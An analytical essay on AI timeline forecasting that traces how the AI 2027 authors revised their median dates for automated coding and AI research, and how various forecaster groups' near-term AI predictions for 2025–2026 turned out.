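The main reason for caution is METR's own study, which found that AI made people between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these results are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, presumably to avoid doing some of the work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. He also had a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and the speedup for coding alone is probably higher.

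When the gain is this small, small measurement errors can shift the date a lot. The gain grows fivefold between an uplift of 1.04x and one of 1.2x, which takes nearly a year at Kokotajlo's rate, but an experiment that measured uplift to within ten percentage points could hardly distinguish the two. Around 2x, the same error would shift the date by less than a month. The method should therefore become more reliable as uplift grows, provided that METR or someone else can recruit people willing to work without AI.

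Some of the gap between 1.2x and 4x may come from people defining productivity differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading of Anthropic's claim, in which the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who did four hours of work in each hour. The title continues "I would radically shorten my timelines", so its author evidently doubts that the claim is true in this sense.

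Another comment on the same post points out that the speed-up of a whole project isn't the average of what its employees experience. Suppose AI makes half of a project's tasks eight times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. The average speed-up across the two halves is 4.5x, but the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of its former time, a speed-up of less than 1.8x. Staff could therefore honestly report a 4x speed-up even if the company as a whole sped up much less.

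### From a speed-up to a replacement

One reader asked how any speed-up could show that a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers. If AI greatly multiplies the output of human coders but produces nothing without them, the company still needs them. AI Futures Project replied that the transition is continuous, with AI doing more and more of the work until it can do all of it, so the speed-up is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to working alone. The reader answered that asking an AI to build a component a programmer has planned is different from a manager asking it to make the whole system work. Top coders might pass a 32x speed-up before any manager could do without them, or managers might learn to get what they need from AI long before coders reach 32x.

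The reply works if the last tasks are ones that AI can already do slowly or badly. At 20x, people still do about 5% of the original work by Kwa's formula. An AI that takes five times as long as a person to do that 5% could plausibly replace the whole staff, but an AI that can't do it at all could not. Data on average speed-ups don't distinguish the two cases. Tests of what AI produces without any programmer involved would be better evidence. The reader suggested one such test, looking at how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software.

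Brendan Halstead thinks it plausible that AI's reasoning about what is true and its alignment with what people want will become the bottleneck. Weaknesses in both already reduce uplift, so the trend partly reflects them. But if reasoning and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could grow more slowly than it does now.

### How much the feedback matters

Naam, who had questioned what time horizons measure, argued in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research may be too weak. This would be a serious problem for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but less serious for the AC date, because the simple uplift model still gives May 2028 with a constant doubling time and no further acceleration from AI-assisted research.

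Kwa's alternative model roughly shows how weaker feedback would affect later milestones. It has eight parameters and leaves out the time horizon and research taste. AI never automates all of the research, and it can't make up for a shortage of people on the remaining tasks. Even so, AI automates 99% of AI research by 2032 in the median simulation. If further software improvements are much harder to find (a difficulty exponent of 0.9, in a range from 0.3 to 1), this date moves to 2034. Kwa got a date after 2036 only by also assuming slow automation.

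His model can't settle the matter, since its inputs are educated guesses and he spent only about 15 hours on it. He wanted to check it against earlier data, but AI did very little of the research before 2025. METR's autumn estimate that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic is more direct evidence against Naam, though the share due to AI was a guess.

### Three methods and one set of authors

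The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar AC dates, which surprised the AI Futures Project and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He writes that he guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. The project had also named uplift and revenue as possible methods in April, in comments under its previous update, so their agreement wasn't why it picked them.

The authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs. Such a bias could have changed the forecast substantially. Varying current uplift alone across its defensible values moves the date from September 2027 to April 2030, and the revenue at which an AC arrives is at least as uncertain.

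All three methods also share the rest of the model, differing only in where they place the AC on the scale of effective compute. If the projection of effective compute is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent teams would be. An easy way to test the agreement would be to have outsiders choose the inputs before anyone runs the model, then see how close the three dates still are.

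### What the authors change after seeing the output

None of the three authors treats the model's output as a finished forecast. Lifland makes the largest known correction to a median. In December 2025, the model's median date for the AC with his inputs was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032. He also moved the date by which the AC is 90% likely to arrive from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland's main reason, then and in August, was that the model probably contains undiscovered mistakes and omissions. Errors could make the dates too early or too late, but the known ones, such as the bug in the *AI 2027* code, have mostly made them too early. In August the authors corrected another error in that direction. They had calibrated the model as if people alone were responsible for the current pace of progress, which understated how fast effective compute was growing, and so how much of it each doubling of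 the horizon required. Lifland now makes a smaller allowance for errors than he did for *AI 2027*, because the new model has had more testing.

Lifland's other reason is that the model assumes training data improve in step with algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would delay the AC a little, at least if synthetic data, which AI systems generate, can't fully replace real data.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought intuitively in December that the AC could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He mostly deferred to the model anyway and accepted a later date. In August he again stayed close to the model, but moved the AC one month earlier because reality seemed to be advancing at about 75% of the speed of the *AI 2027* story, a pace that would put the AC in mid-2027. He also narrowed his range because the three methods gave similar results,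 though how far that justifies a narrower range depends on how independent the methods are.

Halstead thought his forecast from the model was overconfident, so he widened it. He lowered the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a later arrival. He also had some reasons to expect an AC sooner. The model's projections of computing power dated from December, and he had since come to expect more investment. The tests by P-Zero Research also suggested that AI was already close to human experts in research taste.

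All three mostly adjust the model toward faster progress after the AC. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which could matter a great deal within a few years. In December Lifland raised the chance of getting from the AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60% for this reason. Halstead capped the time from the AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, because real research has more sequential steps than the model includes. Lifland and Halstead put the AC later than the model does, but faster progress afterward partly offsets the delay, so their TED-AI dates differ less from the model's than their AC adjustments alone would suggest.

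## The scenario authors' revisions and the reasons they gave

Kokotajlo and Lifland published median dates for years before they had a model whose output they could adjust. In January 2026, Lifland gathered those dates for AI Futures Project from public statements, Metaculus entries and a workshop survey. He relied on memory for some of the reasons for the revisions.

### The medians since 2018

Two sets of entries in these tables are estimates. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the chances Kokotajlo had given for arrival by 2040, first 30% and then 40%. The April 2026 dates are the January dates moved a year and a half earlier, because AI Futures Project reported a shift of about that size for TED-AI.

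Kokotajlo's medians:

| When | Median | Milestone | Move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Human–machine parity | | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | HLMI | Earlier | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Point of no return | Earlier | None recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | Earlier | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | Earlier | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
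| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | Later | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and probably a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | Later | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | AGI | Later | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | Later | The AI Futures Model |
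| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | TED-AI | Earlier | Faster horizon trend, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | SAR | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue methods |
| November 2026 | 2027 | SAR | Earlier | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Lifland's medians:

| When | Median | Milestone | Move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI | | |
| July 2022 | about 2050 | Transformative AI | Earlier | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
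| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Earlier | Forgotten, probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Earlier | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Earlier | Early timelines model, high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | AGI | Earlier | The finished *AI 2027* models |
| July 2025 | 2033 | AGI | Later | Corrections to the model, evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
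| November 2025 | 2035 | AGI | Later | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | TED-AI | Almost none | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | TED-AI | Earlier | Faster horizon trend |
| August 2026 | about 2030 | SAR | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue methods |
| November 2026 | 2027 | SAR | Earlier | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The largest revisions are the least well explained. Kokotajlo's median moved twenty years earlier during 2020 with no recorded reason, though the two dates refer to different events. Lifland's moved twelve years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, and he can only guess why. Both men have explained their revisions much better since 2025, so the recent rows are the ones worth testing.

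In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to choose to work on AI and AI safety. Three years later he moved his median earlier, partly because he was spending time with people in those fields. He doesn't remember enough to say whether he learnt from their arguments or simply conformed.

### Later dates by January 2026

The delay of three to five years that AI Futures Project announced in December 2025 describes its model's output, and the authors' own forecasts changed by different amounts. Much of the delay arose because the new model expects AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Here a bare year means the middle of that year, as in Lifland's own chart:

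| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Later by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's inputs, model output for coding | August 2027 or December 2028 (SC) | Late 2030 (AC) | 2 to 3 years |
| Lifland's stated date for coding | 2030 (SC) | Mid-2032 (AC) | 2 years |
| Lifland's stated date for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's stated date for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2½ years |

The first two rows understate the change because they compare the old date for a superhuman coder with the new date for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone. Lifland's stated date for the coding milestone moved less than the model's output because he had already allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

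His AGI date moved further than his coding date. In April 2025 he had set it by adding a year to his SC date, but by January 2026 he expected two and a half years between the AC and TED-AI. Part of the longer gap comes from the lower bar for an AC, and the rest from the new model's slower progress after coding is automated. With his inputs, the model put TED-AI in about mid-2036, which he considered too late.

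### What the newspapers compared

In January, several newspapers reported the new forecasts as a retreat from 2027. AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the date on the new model's website. The website used Lifland's median inputs by default, but the articles presented its dates as Kokotajlo's view. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

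In the Japanese trade press, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* also describes the website's dates, May 2031 for the AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, as a delay of about four years. The article attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, whereas the project's announcement stressed the smaller boost that AI gives to AI research.

The error was still circulating in October 2026, when Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. That year matches the date the website gives, using Lifland's inputs, for superintelligence, which is a later milestone. The article reported a delay of two and a half years as one of seven, and by then Kokotajlo had already moved his dates earlier twice.

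The journalists had some basis for taking 2027 as the starting point. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The median became 2028 only two months before publication. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) did not include a note explaining that 2027 was the modal year until November 2025. The newspapers were also right about the direction of the change, and were wrong mainly about its size and whose forecast it was.

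The scenario's authors never shared one median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, co-author Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, and a 50% chance that it will by 2034.

### Earlier dates in April 2026

Three months later Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (Lifland's figure around the turn of the year was mid-2032, so his shift may have been closer to two years.) The project's reasons differ in kind:

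| Reason | Kind |
|---|---|
| METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend | New data |
| Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024 | New data |
| Claude Code reached over $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release | New data |
| The authors looked again at what the older horizon measurements implied | Changed judgement |
| Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the horizon required for an AC from three years to one | Changed judgement, prompted by a new model |
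| Some company researchers kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the authors did | Other people's judgement, with little weight |

The project also noted that the AC would arrive in 2028 if events continued at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had published that pace estimate in February.

A simplified calculation can divide Kokotajlo's shift between its two main causes. Suppose that the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at a constant rate. Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes log₂(6,000 / 1.5), or about 12 doublings. Reaching one year takes 10.4. In December Kokotajlo assumed 5.5 months per doubling, and in April four. The waits are:

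| Horizon required | 5.5 months per doubling | 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 66 months | 48 months |
| One working year | 57 months | 42 months |

Together the two changes shorten the wait by 24 months. The faster doubling removes 18 of those months if it is counted first and 16 if it is counted second, or roughly two thirds to three quarters of the total. The lower requirement accounts for the rest. Most of the April shift therefore comes from the trend, which looked faster after METR's new measurements, although the authors' rereading of the old ones also contributed.

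With constant doubling, 66 months from January 2026 would end in mid-2031, and 42 months from April would end in the autumn of 2029. Both dates are more than a year later than Kokotajlo's own, because his full model also allows the doublings to speed up.

The project lists no change in the horizon Lifland required, 125 working years, and he shortened his doubling time by only one month, from 5.5 months to 4.5. Growing from 1.5 hours to 125 working years takes 17.3 doublings, so the shorter doubling time alone saves about 17 months. His stated date moved by about as much. Lifland changed only his reading of the trend, yet his date moved as far as that of a forecaster who had also shortened the required horizon.

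Kokotajlo may have counted Opus 4.6 as evidence twice. He took its measured horizon as support for the faster trend, and because the model impressed him, he also lowered the horizon he thinks an AC needs. The second change is justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he should have expected from its horizon, but not if he was impressed by the same ability that METR had measured.

Stated medians can also be less settled than they look. In the comments on AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster first said his forecasts fell between the two authors', then checked his numbers more closely and decided they were close to Lifland's for both AC and TED-AI. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

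### A small change in August 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their timelines as slightly shorter and their evidence as noticeably better. In this update they added the uplift and revenue methods and made the forecasts conditional on the fastest technically feasible progress.

The new condition could explain a small shift by itself. Suppose a forecaster had allowed a 10% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would delay the AC well past her median date. Once she excludes that possibility, her new median is her old 45th percentile. If each year around the median has a 10% to 15% probability, her median moves four to six months earlier without any news about AI. The effect was probably smaller for Lifland and his co-authors, because some of them had already been ignoring slowdowns.

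Other changes in August had the opposite effect. Besides correcting the calibration error, the authors began simulating the time a company needs to retrain its models before better software takes effect, which makes very fast progress after the AC less likely. A forecast date can therefore stay nearly the same because several larger changes cancel out.

### The jump in November 2026

The next revision was much larger. On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main finding: since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's internal models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, at 29 points a year, up from 15. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were,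 the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Lifland and colleagues combined this figure with METR's guess that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *AI 2027* places that speed-up around April 2027, five months later. The August model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

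When they moved SAR to 2027, five days after METR's report, the authors also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In January, Lifland had not expected TED-AI until 2035. The calculations behind the new SAR forecast still disagree by more than a year:

| Method | Median date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
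| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. Filtering for an outcome to which the model gave a very low probability leaves only its most extreme runs, and these may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a modest speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates moved later. They investigated why their model had given the outcome such a low probability but reached no strong conclusion.

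Any conclusion based on the 1.7x also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused half of it, the factor would be 1.45x. If the total acceleration were only 1.1x, METR's lowest alternative estimate, the factor would be below 1.1x even with the 80% share. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can check the 1.9x against a published curve but have much less evidence for the 80%. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

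Some outside commentators revised their timelines less. thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Naam points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. His evidence comes from a different company and a different kind of task, so both findings could be correct. But his kind of measurement is more relevant, because a superhuman researcher has to do real research.

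Whether the authors were late to revise depends partly on publishing dates. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's report. That estimate still came after the August update, so a monthly forecast would have shown at least two smaller steps instead of the single jump in the quarterly one.

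### Moving goalposts or updating

The critic Gary Marcus treated the late-2025 revisions as an admission of failure. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argues that governments and investors had planned around a date that never had a sound basis. He also claims that Kokotajlo now agrees that AGI will probably not arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which is closer to even odds that it will.

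Someone who protects a failing prediction keeps moving the date later as it approaches. Kokotajlo's record fits this pattern during 2025, when his median went from about two and a half years away in January to almost five years away twelve months later. The rest of the table doesn't fit, because his date stayed at 2027 for the two years before 2025 while the time left shrank, and in 2026 he moved three times towards a date that will soon prove right or wrong. Marcus's reading also doesn't explain why Lifland's median kept getting earlier until April 2025.

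The forecasts are harder to score because the milestones changed. In April 2025 the headline event was the superhuman coder. In December 2025 it became the automated coder, an easier target, and in November 2026 it became the superhuman AI researcher, a harder one, so the November forecast can't be criticized for switching to an easier milestone. A bigger problem is that the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors are calling for an industry-wide pause, and if one happens, their forecast for 2027 can never be shown to be wrong.

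The case for proper updating also has a weakness. The direction of a sound revision shouldn't be predictable from earlier ones, but Kokotajlo's eleven revisions moved his forecast earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would occur about 5% of the time. Excluding the first two moves, which involve reconstructed dates or a different event, raises the probability to 14%. Lifland's ten moves also include only two reversals, which gives a probability of 9%, but he and Kokotajlo share models and evidence, so his record is hardly an independent test.

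Runs like these suggest that the authors revised too little at each step, but the passing of time could also have lengthened the run of later dates in 2025. Publishing intermediate results, as Lifland did in November 2025, also splits one revision into several. The return to 2027 could mean that the authors moved their dates too far in 2025, or that AI research really did accelerate.

The two men gave different reasons for moving their dates later than for moving them earlier. In 2025 they mostly cited better models and corrected errors, and in 2026 they mostly cited measurements of new AI systems. A reader of the August update asked whether they were failing to persuade each other, since their forecasts still differed. Their AGI medians were still about four years apart in January 2026, and they did not both forecast 2027 for SAR until after METR's report.

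### Other forecasters at the same time

FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines, tracks other prominent people's public predictions of when AGI will arrive. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. The tracker's author admits that some of these people's definitions of AGI match only loosely, so the tracker is better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their size.

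*A visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) describes how timelines shortened again in 2026 and connects this with Anthropic's progress. It treats other people's past revisions as a reason to revise now, in keeping with the martingale property.

In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He cited mathematical results that looked creative and P-Zero Research's tests, in which AI's research taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Metaculus's median forecast for general AI also moved earlier by more than two years between June and October.

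These forecasters are far from independent. Kokotajlo moved after talking to Greenblatt, Lifland's earlier dates were partly influenced by Cotra, who now works at METR, and P-Zero's tests influenced both Lifland and Clark. A few pieces of evidence can reach many people this way and make their agreement look stronger than it is. The shared shift to earlier dates in 2026 is still more informative than the shared shift to later dates in 2025, because the passage of time alone could have produced a common delay but can't explain why so many dates moved earlier.

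## How near-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a median date in the 2030s or 2040s, but many of the people who gave such dates also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026, and some of those have already proved right or wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Language models had scored much higher than participants expected on three benchmarks, and in July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to these outcomes in 2022:

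| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast all four outcomes better than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be very strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the outcomes were independent, but they mostly share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of less than four.

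Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but here the superforecasters were closer. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts forecast $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. A forecaster who usually expects little change will do well on questions like these but badly on questions about AI when it is advancing rapidly.

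The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the extended trend.

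### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected AI early

A very different group answered a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, around the start of 2025. Half of its 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Question | At the time | Forecast | Result |
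|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
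| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%.)

These respondents forecast benchmarks fairly well, with misses in both directions, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting point of $4.7 billion because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point, still well short of actual revenue.

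They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, a 30% chance for weapons such as biological ones, and a 65% chance for AI acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. Answering 50% each time would have given a slightly lower squared error, although three questions are too few to tell skill from luck.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to trust one group's HLMI dates over the other's.

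### The LEAP panel's early misses

LEAP, the institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, has also made forecasts that events have overtaken. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews several of them. He writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, so he can compare his own answers with other people's:

| Question | Panel | Todd | Outcome so far |
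|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | | $100 billion by July 2026 |

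LEAP asked experts to forecast models' scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't say which problems it covers.

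One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. A score of 33% is five correct answers, and 53% would be eight. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model whose true success rate was 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. GPT-5.2's score therefore suggests that the experts' forecast was too low, but not precisely by how much.

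In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. Experts forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months takes 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months, which is close to the average rate METR had measured since 2019. If the panelists had assumed a doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo did that April, they would have forecast a little over six hours. The experts' median was thus close to what someone would forecast if they thought the faster growth since 2024 was temporary.

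### Unsolved mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

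If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, AI reached the milestone 28 years before the researchers' median date. But nobody has formally validated the result yet, and validation could take several years. OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems, so AI may well have met a somewhat lower standard even if the Navier–Stokes solution contains an error.

A median of 2054 still allows some chance of a solution by 2026. Someone who expected to wait about 30 years, with the same chance of success each year, would have given a solution by September 2026 a probability of about 4%. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. A single result at those odds is surprising but could occur even if the forecasts were reasonable. The survey's date for this task is also twelve years later than its date for HLMI, a larger inconsistency of the same kind as in the 2023 round.

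### Scoring before the deadline

Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts somewhat better, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Advances that the company heads expected within six months usually took six to 18. That error is small in months, but at the same ratio, AGI forecast in three years could take nine.

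His results call for some caution because he scores himself and chose which questions to discuss. Of the five formal forecasts he reviews, he counts three as within his stated range and two as much too low. Two of those three are for the end of 2026, so they can still turn out wrong. One is his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may be too high.

A review in October is also more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. If someone forecasts a record score of 32% by the end of the year, a score of 40% in January already shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast of 99% was too high until the year is over. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because Epoch AI scored it after its deadline, and its benchmark forecasts missed in both directions. Even so, scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro passed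 the panel's forecasts by such wide margins that early scoring can't be the main reason those forecasts looked too low.

Todd gives two reasons why his earlier forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one that rises from 10% to 20%, because the odds of a correct answer roughly double in both cases. On FrontierMath, those odds grew about 33-fold during 2025 and then 24-fold in about nine months. In percentage points, the same gains were 38 and 54, which looks like a large acceleration.

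### The economy

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct, but he sees little sign so far that it is transforming the world, as was also predicted.

This success is weak evidence about who will be right later, because people who predicted early dates mostly made the same near-term forecast. *AI 2027* itself describes a fairly normal economy until early 2027, followed by sudden change, as a commenter on the blog Second Thoughts observes.

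The next economic forecasts will be more informative but will resolve later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 while American GDP, productivity and labour force participation stay close to their historical trends. In the working paper of the same name, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, so a forecaster who is wrong about benchmarks could still be right about GDP.

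### How the AI 2027 authors grade their scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo described how they use their near-term predictions in *AI 2027* to estimate a date for the automated coder (AC). A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events broadly resemble it. If they do, she estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjusts her forecast accordingly. A pace of 100% means events are exactly on schedule.

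OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example of how to compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't until October. The rise took about two and a half months in the scenario and about six in reality, so the real pace was around 40% of the scenario's. The authors' own figure was 44%.

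OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified scores fell short of the prediction, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast one uses. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as in the faulty graph the team had published.

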